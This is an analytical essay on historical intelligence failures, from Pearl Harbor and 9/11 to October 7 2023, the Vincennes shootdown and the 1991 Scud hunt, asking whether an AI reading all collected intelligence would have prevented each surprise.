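There were also many general warnings before al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001 and killed nearly 3,000 people. The Hoover Institution lists 1998 intelligence about a plan to fly an aircraft full of explosives into the World Trade Center, and 33 communications in the summer of 2001 that suggested a possible imminent attack. None of these warnings identified which people to stop, but the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report traced several leads that might have.

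The best missed chance to uncover the September 11 plot involved Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. Late in 1999, NSA intercepts showed that men named Khalid and Nawaf would travel to a meeting in Malaysia. The 9/11 Commission found that the NSA's database held enough information to work out Nawaf's surname, but the agency saw its job as answering requests, and no one asked it to identify him. The CIA identified Mihdhar on his way to the meeting and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a US visa, but did not put him on the watchlist that border officers used. In March 2000, the CIA learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles in January, and it did not tell the FBI.

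Both men lived in San Diego for a time under their own names. Officials added them to the watchlist only in late August 2001, when they were already in the country. The FBI's New York office treated the search as routine and gave it to a single agent. The Commission thought the FBI might have found the two men if it had tried much harder, and could then have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in another case.

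In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters about the number of suspicious people taking aviation courses in Arizona. The agent raised the possibility that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American flight schools, and proposed that the FBI compile a list of them. The managers the memo was addressed to did not see it before the attacks. However, the agent was thinking more of bombs on aircraft than of suicide pilots, and the 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot.

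It might have made FBI headquarters take Zacarias Moussaoui more seriously. In August, a flight school in Minnesota reported Moussaoui, who had little flying experience and wanted to train on a jumbo jet simulator. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying, and FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search his laptop. Headquarters thought there was too little evidence linking him to a foreign power to get the warrant the agents needed. The CIA's director heard about the case in a briefing, but nobody told the acting director of the FBI. On 13 September, two days after the attacks, Britain received intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, and passed it on the same day.

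The two intercepts that were not translated until 12 September were a small matter compared with the Commission's broader complaint that nobody was in charge of the whole case. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and treat what they find, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

### A bomb on Christmas Day

In 2004, Congress created a Director of National Intelligence and gave the new National Counterterrorism Center the task of pulling together reports on terrorism from all the agencies. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to use a bomb hidden in his underwear to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. The bomb burned without exploding properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

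Abdulmutallab's father had warned officials at the US embassy in Nigeria in November that his son had become involved with extremists in Yemen. The embassy reported this, and analysts entered Abdulmutallab's name in a database of about half a million known or suspected terrorists. The government had separate intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen wanted to attack the United States and was working with a Nigerian. No one connected the reports, so he was never added to the much shorter no-fly list. An official had also misspelled his name when checking for a visa, and at first the State Department believed he didn't have one.

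The White House's review in January 2010 concluded that the agencies had collected and shared enough information to have a chance of stopping him, but had failed to connect and understand it. The review also found weak search tools and, again, no clear responsibility for following up a threat. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted 14 points of failure, including an FBI analyst's misconfigured computer, which hid some of the relevant reports.

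AI would have helped more in this case than in any other discussed here. The father had supplied a full name, a place and a reason for concern, and analysts needed to match these with other reports they could already open. A program could plausibly have done this overnight, but the official reviews did not try to answer whether it would also have flagged thousands of equally credible suspects from Nigeria, Yemen and Britain.

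### Judgement, organisation or missing evidence

Scholars of these cases fall roughly into three schools. One blames human judgement. It includes Betts, whose argument that failures are inevitable rests largely on how leaders think, and Robert Jervis, who studied the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution and its mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis argued that many of the analysts' inferences were reasonable, and that better methods would have made them less certain about Iraq without making them right. A. R. Northridge's CIA article *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now* blames the stereotype that Japanese pilots had poor eyesight and Japanese engineers could only copy. Many Americans believed this, although foreign officers who had watched Japan fight in China had reported that its forces were competent.

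The 1973 war is the best case for the school that blames intelligence failures on analysts' assumptions. This school's remedies are the least certain, since every analyst needs some assumptions and reading more may not help. Experiments suggest that extra information can make analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

In *Spying Blind* (2007), Amy Zegart argues that the CIA and FBI failed as organisations to adapt when the Cold War ended, and kept rules, careers and habits that suited a different enemy. She found that the government had fully carried out only 35 of the 340 recommendations for improving intelligence that commissions and study groups made in the decade before the attacks. The Hazmi and Mihdhar case fits this account closely, as does Kimmel's silence towards Short. The congressional committee of 1946 had recommended merging Army and Navy intelligence for much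 the same reason, though it also warned that no system could make up for a lack of "alertness and imagination".

The attempted Christmas Day bombing of 2009 is hard to explain on this view, because by then Congress had reorganised the agencies and analysts could see one another's files. Zegart could fairly answer that the reforms had widened access to the files but left responsibility as vague as before.

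A third group of scholars argues that the evidence was not good enough. Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) and Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) take this view, and Kahn puts it most bluntly: "There were no true signals, no clear indications of the attack." Tokyo never told its ambassadors in Washington about the plan and never sent the strike force a radio message that mentioned Pearl Harbor. The diplomatic telegrams did not contain the target, so better analysis of them could not have revealed it.

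### The unread naval code

Kahn's argument seems to directly refute the idea that Americans had too much data. But the US Navy had also collected many messages it could not read, and their contents matter to both sides of the debate.

To encode a message in JN-25, the Japanese fleet's main code, a clerk looked up each word or phrase in a book of about 30,000 five-digit numbers. The clerk then disguised each number by adding another from a second book, digit by digit and without carrying, so that 24718 plus 58361 became 72079. A codebreaker had to strip off the added number and then work out what the original one meant. By late 1941 the Americans understood the disguise but had recovered too few of the meanings. Kahn estimates that they could understand 10 to 15% of each message. Wilford, in *Decoding Pearl Harbor*, argues from contemporary reports and letters that the U.S. Navy could regularly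 decode part of the system from November, though how much text this yielded is uncertain.

Parker, in *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, a study from the NSA's history office, blames a shortage of people. Most of the Navy's codebreakers and linguists were busy with diplomatic traffic. ibiblio's *Pacific Buildup*, a chapter of Parker's longer history, reports that in 1940 the head of the codebreaking unit complained that he had only 55 of the 75 people he was allowed. Pacific stations sent most of their intercepts to Washington by sea or air mail. Between early September and 4 December 1941 they forwarded 26,581 messages in JN-25 and four other naval systems, and the Navy read none of these systems as the messages came in.

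Codebreakers who returned to the surviving messages in 1945 and 1946 found that the missing carriers had been practising with specially modified torpedoes against large warships at anchor. Three carriers were to take extra fuel as deck cargo, and the navy had modified oilers to refuel ships at sea. Parker concludes that the messages revealed a naval target far beyond the fleet's normal range.

Kahn calls this hindsight because none of the messages named Pearl Harbor, which seems too strict a standard. Anyone who read them in November would have had strong reason to doubt that the carriers were staying at home, and few anchorages that far from Japan held large enemy warships. Kimmel had also believed that aerial torpedoes could not run in water as shallow as Pearl Harbor's. But Parker makes the inference sound easier than it would have been. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Books & Publications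 Section* describes a set of 188 intercepts that together would clearly have indicated Japan's intentions. If they all came from the 26,581, they were about one message in 140. The people who picked them out also already knew about the attack.

The Navy had more data than it could process, which left its analysts with too little evidence. Abundant machine labour would have helped enormously, but it may not do the same for a modern archive. Codebreakers could break JN-25 by working patiently through a large pile of messages, whereas no publicly known method breaks well-implemented modern encryption, however many messages they collect.

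The Battle of Midway, six months later, shows what the Navy could do once it could read the code. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort worked out that Japan was planning a major attack on the American base at Midway Island. The messages called the target "AF", so there was some doubt that it was Midway. To check, the Americans had Midway radio in plain English that it was short of fresh water, and they soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Rochefort had led the same unit before Pearl Harbor, so the improvement is good evidence for Levite and Dahl. The comparison is imperfect because by then the country was at war, its admirals were keen to listen, and the Navy had moved its codebreakers off diplomatic work.

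### Hindsight and the attacks that never happened

All of these accounts share a weakness. Investigators start from an attack and look back for signals that pointed to it, so they find some. To know what a signal was worth, they would also have to count how often it appeared when no attack followed. Japan's carriers vanished from American radio intelligence three times in 1941, and an attack followed only once. Such counts are rare in official inquiries, which exist partly to decide who should resign. The Agranat Commission, for example, judged the generals but declined to judge the political responsibility of ministers.

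Successes also leave less of a record, because governments don't appoint commissions when analysts correctly say that war is unlikely or when a tip leads to a quiet arrest. If analysts in those cases also relied on preconceptions, ignored junior officers and kept files to themselves, these habits can't by themselves explain the failures.

Dahl tried to correct for this in a 2011 article, *The Plots That Failed*, which collected 176 plots against American targets that the authorities had foiled or that had failed for other reasons. Officials who stopped a plot tended to have precise information about particular people, much of it from informants, undercover officers and members of the public. They rarely succeeded by imaginatively combining scattered hints. Dahl's book adds that precise warning works only if decision-makers are willing to listen, and that broad strategic warnings, which are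 common before successful attacks, seldom lead to much action.

In 1993, the FBI failed to stop one plot in New York and stopped another. It had an informant, Emad Salem, among a group of Islamist militants, but stopped using him in 1992. In February 1993, men connected with the group bombed the World Trade Center. The FBI took Salem back, and in June it arrested others who were mixing explosives for attacks on the city's tunnels and landmarks. The FBI's analysis had not improved in those four months, but it again had an informant among the militants.

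Foiled plots are also an imperfect sample. Some were stings, and the plotters might never have managed anything without the government's help. Agencies disclose informants in court more readily than intercepts, so Dahl's figures may understate what electronic surveillance contributed. The figures still suggest that a watcher gains more from one source close to the plotters than from better analysis of everything else. An AI could perhaps obtain such a source by listening through a suspect's phone, but that would mean collecting new information, which has its own limits, and not just reading old files faster.

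The table is based on a hypothetical system that reads, translates and cross-references everything a government already collects as soon as it arrives. The system cannot break new codes, collect anything more or overrule anyone.

| Failure | What the system would have changed | Would that alone have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's request for harbour reports, November 1941 | Translation up to 18 days sooner | It would have fixed the delay, but officials would probably still have seen routine spying |
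| Unread Japanese naval messages | Little without the missing code meanings | No, though codebreaking as well might have prevented the surprise |
| Kimmel not telling Short about the burning of codes | Both could have seen the news, if secrecy rules allowed | Doubtful, given what Short already knew |
| Radar detection of the raid | Nothing, because operators had seen the aircraft | No |
| Siman-Tov's reports, October 1973 | Senior analysts would have seen them | Doubtful, since those analysts held the conception |
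| Aman's estimate that war was unlikely | Very little | No |
| Hazmi and Mihdhar | A link between the intercepts, the visa and the flight to Los Angeles | Largely, if border officers and the FBI had received it and acted |
| Phoenix memo | The right managers would have seen it in July 2001 | No, in the Commission's judgement |
| Moussaoui | A link between the arrest and that summer's warnings | Perhaps, but agents still lacked a warrant, and news of the training camp came only after the attacks |
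| Intercepts of 10 September 2001 | Translation two days sooner | No, because they gave no time, place or target |
| Abdulmutallab, December 2009 | A link between the father's warning and the reports from Yemen | Probably, if the match had put him on the no-fly list |

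## October 7, 2023: surprise in a closely watched territory

By 2023, Israel could watch the Gaza Strip far more closely than the US Navy could ever watch Japan. Gaza is about 40 kilometres long, and Israel had built defences along its border above and below ground. Soldiers monitored the border through cameras, drones flew overhead, and Aman's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, intercepted communications. Aman had also spent half a century studying its failure of 1973. If dense surveillance could prevent a surprise attack anywhere, it should have prevented one from Gaza.

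On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, broke through the barrier. The attackers killed almost 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that about 5,000 attackers crossed, while Israel's Southern Command had considered a worst case of about 70. The Israeli military judged the surprise more severe than in 1973, when leaders had at least been arguing about whether to call up the reserves.

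### The Jericho Wall plan

Hamas began discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, according to DW's report on the Israeli military's inquiry, which drew on captured documents and interrogations. Yahya Sinwar developed the idea after becoming the group's leader in Gaza in 2017. Raad Saad, a senior commander, turned it into a detailed plan to overrun the Gaza Division, the Israeli formation guarding the border, and attack Israeli territory.

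Israel obtained an early, conceptual version of the plan in 2018 and named it "Jericho Wall". Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, did not consider it a realistic threat. Aman obtained a more operational version in May 2022. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* reports that the army did little with it. The Operations Directorate held two discussions that year. In November, a roughly 60-page Southern Command document gave one page to the possibility of a large attack above ground, which it called a "raid".

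Most senior officers thought the plan showed what kind of force Hamas wanted to build, not what it was about to do. Armies keep plans they never use, and the General Staff was more worried about Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets. But some officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack didn't know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018. A plan that an enemy has kept and refined for five years is better evidence of intention than a single document. People familiar with the discussions told Ynetnews that commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known this history.

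Herzi Halevi, who had run both Aman and Southern Command before becoming chief of staff in January 2023, first heard of the plan after the war had begun. Whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu knew about it is still disputed. Bergman and Robovitch (2026), in *The document Netanyahu published is full of lies and distortions*, reject his account and write that the plan did reach him.

In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on the Jericho Wall plan, but Zitun reports that the army took no action. Finkelman concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised its preparations as a drill or if Israel mistook them for a defensive alert prompted by fear of an Israeli attack.

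### Warnings in the summer of 2023

In July 2023, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom Israeli reports call V, noticed that a recent Hamas exercise closely followed the Jericho Wall plan. V warned that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out. Superiors called the scenario "totally imaginative", but the warnings led to a meeting. The Gaza Division then prepared a document about a large invasion in which Hamas planned to take up to 250 hostages. A few days before the attack, V wrote to senior intelligence officers again, saying it was "no longer a plan only on paper".

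V was right about the method, place and scale of the attack, but had no date. A division can't keep its soldiers on full alert for months, so responding to a warning without a date requires a more permanent change, such as a larger garrison, and senior officers have to believe the warning to make one. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that this officer is thought to have firmly rejected the scenario. Testimony to a later inquiry identified only two or three fairly junior people in Aman who insisted that the plan was usable. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people inside Aman had warned of danger in 1973, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. An AI that only summarised the analysts' reports would therefore have repeated the mistake. To avoid it,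 the AI would have had to read the raw material and disagree with nearly everybody.

The soldiers who watched the border cameras, most of them young women, reported Palestinians digging holes and planting explosives near the fence. Hamas had done some of this work under cover of protests there. The army responded to the protests by setting up "red teams" to question its assumptions, including the belief that Hamas was deterred. At the end of September, the teams largely agreed that Sinwar was pragmatic and did not want an escalation.

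The head of Aman's permanent devil's advocate unit reportedly disagreed, and sent four warnings in three weeks that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. Two groups with much the same job had reached opposite conclusions from the same intelligence service's files. The devil's advocate was closer to the truth, but someone whose duty is to disagree will usually be wrong, so readers learn to discount their warnings.

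### The warning paradox

Officers may also have hesitated because a warning at the beginning of 2023 had not been followed by an attack. Some reports say that Hamas had planned to attack on the eve of Passover that April, but called it off after it noticed changes in Israel's deployment and began to fear it had informers. If so, the warning was correct and it worked, but the army then recorded it as a false alarm, which is the warning paradox that Betts described.

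Zitun gives a different reason for the delay, reporting that Hamas postponed the attack to improve the readiness of the Nukhba, its elite force. The reported dates also vary. Zitun mentions the autumn holidays of 2022 and Passover 2023, Ynetnews mentions the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, and DW adds that Hamas considered using the plan in May 2021. Ynetnews also reports that neither Aman nor the Shin Bet identified the near-attacks at the time, which makes it less likely that a specific Israeli warning stopped them.

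An analyst reviewing the files would have had trouble distinguishing a deterred attack, a postponed attack and a genuine drill, because from Israel's side of the fence all three end with nothing happening. Hamas may have nearly invaded on some of the nights that Aman counted as harmless, so anyone who took those nights as evidence that such activity was harmless may have been mistaken.

A machine that learns from outcomes has the same problem. If a warning system correctly warns of ten planned attacks, and each time the defender reacts so visibly that the attacker calls off the attack, its record will show ten false alarms and no successes. A sensible commander would switch it off. An AI that accounted for this could treat "no attack" as weak evidence about what the enemy had intended. It could also look for signs of a cancelled operation, such as assault units standing down just after Israeli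 troops moved, but it would still need some way to observe those units.

### The night of 6 October

Late on Friday 6 October, the Shin Bet learned that people in Gaza had switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let phones work on Israeli networks. *Two more signs revealed before the October 7 massacre* (Baruch, 2026) gives the number as 45. The head of the Shin Bet and senior officers of Southern Command thought this serious enough to go to their headquarters. But Hamas had activated such cards before, during exercises.

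At least four other signs reached Aman or Southern Command that night. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) lists unusual movements in the rocket units, changes in anti-tank deployments, suspicious activity around senior officials, and movement near a bunker belonging to Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military commander. The Russian-language report *Новые подробности провала 7 октября* (Israelinfo) adds that a drone recorded a rocket launcher being prepared to fire. Israel's military censor did not clear some of these details for publication until November 2026.

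The English article says that Israel detected the commander, Deif, entering an emergency tunnel. *Now it can be published* (Ben Kimon and Eyal, 2026), a Hebrew article by the same two reporters, says that the activity suggested Hamas was putting the tunnel into use, but that nobody had definitely identified Deif. The Hebrew version is probably the better guide to what officers knew at the time, because it separates what they observed from what they might have inferred.

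The officers on duty found an innocent explanation for each sign. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, an account of the military's inquiry into that night, reports that similar things had happened in earlier weeks, months and years. Hamas also had a new reason to be nervous. Details leaked from an Israeli cabinet meeting the week before suggested that Israel was considering killing senior Hamas figures, who might naturally have gone underground. The border was unusually calm after a summer of Friday riots, and one intelligence officer had "nothing to write in my daily report".

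By then Finkelman headed Southern Command. In a telephone assessment at about 3 a.m., according to Zitun, Finkelman attributed Hamas's behaviour to a drill or to fear of an Israeli attack, the two mistakes Finkelman had warned about fifteen months earlier. Evidently, someone can know about a type of mistake in general and still not recognise it on a particular night.

Finkelman and Halevi decided not to raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division. They worried that Hamas would notice soldiers moving at the border and realise that Israel had detected its secret activity. Israel might then lose the source. They still asked the air force to prepare two drones and raise the readiness of air defence units, and Southern Command planned more aerial surveillance for the next day. An officer briefed Netanyahu's military secretary at 6:15 a.m. The attack began about fifteen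 minutes later, and 157 of the 671 soldiers died in the fighting that day.

### What the inquiries concluded

In the core inquiries released in February 2025, the military said that nobody had detected any sign of the event in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". V's emails make this hard to accept unless "the event" means an attack on that particular morning. In the same inquiries, the military counted at least ten warning signs in the two years before the war.

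An expert committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries and interviewed about 80 people. It reported in November 2025. Israel National News lists the six causes it identified:

- a mistaken conception of Hamas and the threat from Gaza
- an intelligence failure, both in understanding that threat and in warning of it
- too little attention to Jericho Wall
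- a flawed organisational and operational culture
- a lasting gap between the threats the army defined and its preparations for them
- poor decisions and deployment on the last night

The committee also concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, as Lappin reports in *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'*. According to i24NEWS's *IDF review panel*, the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence". The committee believed that professional analysis of this material could have led to an alert and a significant operational response.

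This is the strongest official support for the idea that a better reader would have prevented the surprise, but it calls for caution. The committee's main job was to judge the quality of other people's inquiries, and it found that they had not adequately covered the Jericho Wall affair or how the army handled intelligence reports over the years. Bob's *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* reports that five of the inquiries needed redoing. The committee also looked only at the military, leaving out ministers and the Shin Bet, and its members already knew which reports had turned out to matter.

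Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate Jericho Wall. In July 2026, while still investigating, Numa criticised the army's reliance on technology. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes him as shocked that "very serious people" thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. A transcript may lose a joke, a hint or a change of tone that somebody who knows the culture may catch. Numa gave no example of a message that the software had spoiled, so his remarks are better evidence of an attitude in the units than of a cause of the surprise. A more capable AI might interpret speech as well as the people Numa wanted to keep, but an army that had already dismissed its human experts would find it hard to check the AI's interpretations.

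No state commission, the kind of inquiry that investigated the 1973 war, has yet reported on October 7. Netanyahu long opposed one. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that a newly elected parliament voted 65 to 50 for such a commission in a preliminary reading on 25 November 2026. The bill must pass three more readings, and the commission would then have a year to publish an interim report. Until then, the public record depends heavily on leaks, what the censor permits, and the army's investigations of itself.

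### What Israel did not hear

The claim that Israel had enough information must also account for what it missed. Hamas reportedly used wired telephones for early planning and kept digital communication to a minimum because it knew Unit 8200 was good at intercepting it. Most of those who would take part did not know the plan. According to the inquiry into the last night, Hamas first briefed dozens of operatives on the Friday. Hundreds knew by that evening, and thousands of Gazans joined overnight. Before Friday, then, Israel could have intercepted very few conversations about the plan.

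Hamas may also have used Israeli surveillance to reassure Israel. Some reports suggest that its members used channels they assumed Israel was monitoring to talk about wanting to avoid a war. Hamas reportedly passed Israel information about Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it stayed out of the fighting between that group and Israel in May 2023. This behaviour fitted Aman's belief that Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern Gaza. Intercepting more on such channels would have produced more false reassurance.

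Israel had also stopped listening to some useful sources. It gave up monitoring Hamas's hand-held radios about a year before the attack, the New York Times reported. Unit 8200 concentrated on senior leaders and, by policy, did not actively track lower-ranking commanders and fighters. On the night of the attack, hundreds of their devices were active, but Aman had no location data for them. One captured attacker told interrogators about calling family to say goodbye and then calling a commander about a forgotten grenade launcher.

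Human sources might have filled some of these gaps, but the Shin Bet found it much harder to operate in Gaza after Israel withdrew in 2005 and Hamas took power in 2007. In the months before the attack, Israeli officials reportedly concluded that their coverage of Hamas's intentions was getting worse.

Some of these gaps would be easy for AI to fill. An intelligence service with plenty of AI labour has much less reason to ignore thousands of junior fighters or abandon a radio network because it seems dull. It could have noticed that an unusual number of fighters were awake, moving and phoning home. But AI could not have recovered a conversation on a line Israel had not tapped, or Sinwar's private reasons for choosing the date.

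The Turgeman committee's finding is compatible with this list of gaps, because an army needs less information to justify waking its soldiers than to know that an invasion is coming. Israel very probably had enough to justify waking them.

### If an AI had read everything

Suppose an AI had been reading everything Israel collected through the night before the attack, including reports that secrecy rules kept apart. It was free to question the official view but could not collect new intelligence or give orders. Full access is a large assumption, because the inquiry found that even senior officers had seen only part of the intelligence that night. Those who controlled the most secret sources would have had to trust the AI with them.

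Such a system would probably have been most useful months earlier. It could have matched the 2018 and 2022 versions of Jericho Wall and compared both with the exercise V reported. It could then have added the observers' reports of digging and explosives, and the changes Hamas made in the final year to its artillery and barrier-breaching equipment. This evidence would not have given a date, but it would have been good reason to question a worst case of 70 attackers and to ask for a larger garrison.

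On the night itself, the AI could have put the five signs side by side within seconds. Officers judged them one at a time and found a harmless explanation for each, which is easier than finding one explanation for all five. The table compares the three most plausible explanations for the five signs together.

| What Israel observed | Hamas is holding a drill | Hamas fears an Israeli strike | Hamas is about to attack |
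|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens of Israeli SIM cards switched on | Plausible, as it had happened in earlier drills | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Rocket units preparing | Plausible | Plausible, in order to retaliate | Expected |
| Anti-tank units changing position | Plausible | Plausible, in case Israeli tanks came | Expected |
| Activity around senior figures and Deif's emergency tunnel | Odd, unless the drill included the leaders | Expected after the cabinet leak | Expected |
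| A quiet border | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible, as a way of lulling Israel |

An attack easily explains every row, so the AI should have sharply raised its estimate of the chance of an attack. The other two explanations remain possible, especially together. Hamas might have held an alert exercise because it feared a strike, which would account for nearly everything. Such nights were also far more common than an invasion, which had never happened.

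The AI could have searched the archive for earlier nights with the same combination of signs. Nobody has published how many there were. If there were none, the case for an alert would have been very strong. Four or five would have looked reassuring, though one or two of them might have been the nights when Hamas nearly attacked. I think a well-calibrated system would have reported a serious chance of an attack by morning, perhaps one in five or one in three. Those figures are guesses, but I see little in the published evidence that would have justified 95%.

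### Whether commanders would have acted

Gershon HaCohen, another retired general, thinks none of this would have mattered. "When the conception is wrong, the warnings do nothing," he told Cohen (2026) in *The problem was not in the intelligence*, the day after the censor released the latest details. He argues that waking the prime minister would have changed nothing, because the officers had no idea why Hamas's leaders were going into tunnels or what form an attack might take, and the army had not prepared for a defensive battle anyway. By his count, only two positions along the whole Gaza border were ready to fight.

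The military's own inquiry took the opposite view. It concluded that an alert would probably have gone out if a single authority had had the full picture, that the army could have improved its readiness without giving away its sources, and that this might at least have disrupted the invasion.

HaCohen's claim about belief is better supported than the one about the battle. Finkelman had studied the plan and still expected a drill. Aman's chief, Aharon Haliva, was on holiday and took no part in the night's consultations, but he reportedly said later that he too would have judged it a drill that could wait until morning. An AI's estimate of one in three might have met the same reaction, particularly if the AI had raised an alarm in the spring and nothing had happened.

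But a commander didn't need to believe an invasion was coming to wake 671 people. They would have lost some sleep, and there were several hours to order an alert. An alert would not have stopped 5,000 attackers at the fence, but it could have put soldiers in their positions, brought battalion commanders back from leave and got aircraft ready. The Turgeman committee found that the air force and navy could have responded faster if alerts had come earlier. Even a modest improvement in the response might have saved many lives.

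The army once had a way to get part of this benefit without intelligence. Doron Avital, a former special forces commander, told Lappin that the army had neglected the dawn alert, an old routine in which soldiers at outposts get up before first light and man their positions. Hamas attacked at about sunrise. A daily routine also avoids the warning paradox, because nobody counts a quiet morning as a false alarm.

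## Military sensor fusion in combat

The officers watching Gaza had to judge what people intended to do. A warship's crew tracking an aircraft starts with facts that are easier to establish, such as where it is and whether it is climbing, which radar can measure directly. Sensor fusion usually gets these right, but the crew can still act on wrong information when the correct data is on their screens.

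### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar and other readings into one picture of the ship's surroundings. It detected the Airbus from 47 nautical miles away, just after takeoff from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. It then tracked the plane correctly until the missiles hit. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. According to the tapes, the plane climbed the whole way, but the ship's captain, Will Rogers, was told that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

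The crew misidentified Flight 655 as an F-14 because of a mistake in data association. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and Flight 655 sent only a type of code that any aircraft can use. A sailor selected the plane on a console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on the screen followed the plane, but the receiver stayed set to the area around the airport because its range changed only when someone adjusted it by hand. It picked up one burst of a code that Iranian F-14s used, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, and the sailor reported Flight 655 as an F-14.

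The second mistake came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, when a petty officer began reporting that the plane was descending, although the petty officer's own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress are so sure of a story that they reject data that don't fit it. Three others supported the report, though perhaps not independently, and Rogers's adviser on air threats passed it on without checking the console. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the large screens in front of him couldn't show altitude as it changed. He made his decision less than four minutes after first hearing of the threat.

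Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The investigators traced one of these memories to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea. The first public account contained similar errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described the plane as diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its air corridor.

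Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this because a climbing aircraft could also attack, and this one was flying towards the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crowe was right that altitude doesn't reveal intent. But five days earlier, the Navy had sent its ships in the Gulf a timetable that listed Flight 655 among the Sunday departures from Bandar Abbas. The flight left 27 minutes late that Sunday and stayed inside its corridor.

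An AI that considered the timetable, the corridor and the climb together would very probably have identified a late airliner, and it could have contradicted the petty officer immediately. The crew had too little attention to spare in the middle of a gunfight, and much simpler changes might also have helped. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

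### The missile hunt of 1991

Unlike the crew of Flight 655, the Iraqi missile crews that the United States and its allies searched for in the 1991 Gulf War were trying to hide. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles from trucks, 40 at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, about 29 for every missile launched. According to the magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, UN inspectors found no hard evidence after the war that these air attacks had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

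A launch revealed the truck's position, but only briefly. The crew could be five miles away in ten minutes, so a pilot who arrived then might have to search 78 square miles. The area grows with the square of the delay, so if the truck kept going at the same speed for another ten minutes, the pilot would have to search more than 300 square miles.

Iraqi crews also camouflaged their launchers and often moved them at night. SOF News' *Desert Storm* describes sophisticated decoy vehicles that drew coalition aircraft away from real ones, and confusion over which attacks had succeeded. The decoys therefore led the coalition to waste attacks and misjudge how many launchers remained. Commandos on the ground seem to have done better. One group reportedly found nine launchers under a bridge on the road from Baghdad to Amman.

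The air campaign may still have reduced Iraq's rate of fire. Iraq launched about five missiles a day in the first ten days and about one a day after that, a drop the US Department of Defense (1996) attributes to the intensity of the hunt. Crews can't easily launch while they are hiding. But Iraq may also have been saving missiles, since commandos reported finding preparations for a final barrage of up to 29. On 25 February, a Scud still hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. A lower rate of fire can reasonably count as a partial success in a conventional war, but not for an attacker planning a nuclear first strike.

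### Drones in wooden cabins

By 2025, drone surveillance of the front line in Ukraine was so close that vehicles near it were in constant danger. Yet on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service surprised Russia by attacking several air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into the country and launched far behind the front. Lorries carried the drones in wooden cabins, under roofs that opened by remote control. One of the bases hit in the attack, which Ukraine called Operation Spiderweb, was Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

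President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took more than 18 months to prepare. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Even the lower figure includes strategic bombers, which Russia could not easily replace.

Russia has a large domestic security service and wide powers to intercept communications, but a lorry carrying a cabin looks like any other lorry. Perhaps a system with every customs form, rental contract and phone record could have picked out the ones used in the attack. Nobody outside Russia knows what data its agencies had collected, so the attack is weak evidence about how well they could have analysed that data. It is better evidence that a country can watch one area closely and still be open to attack from another.

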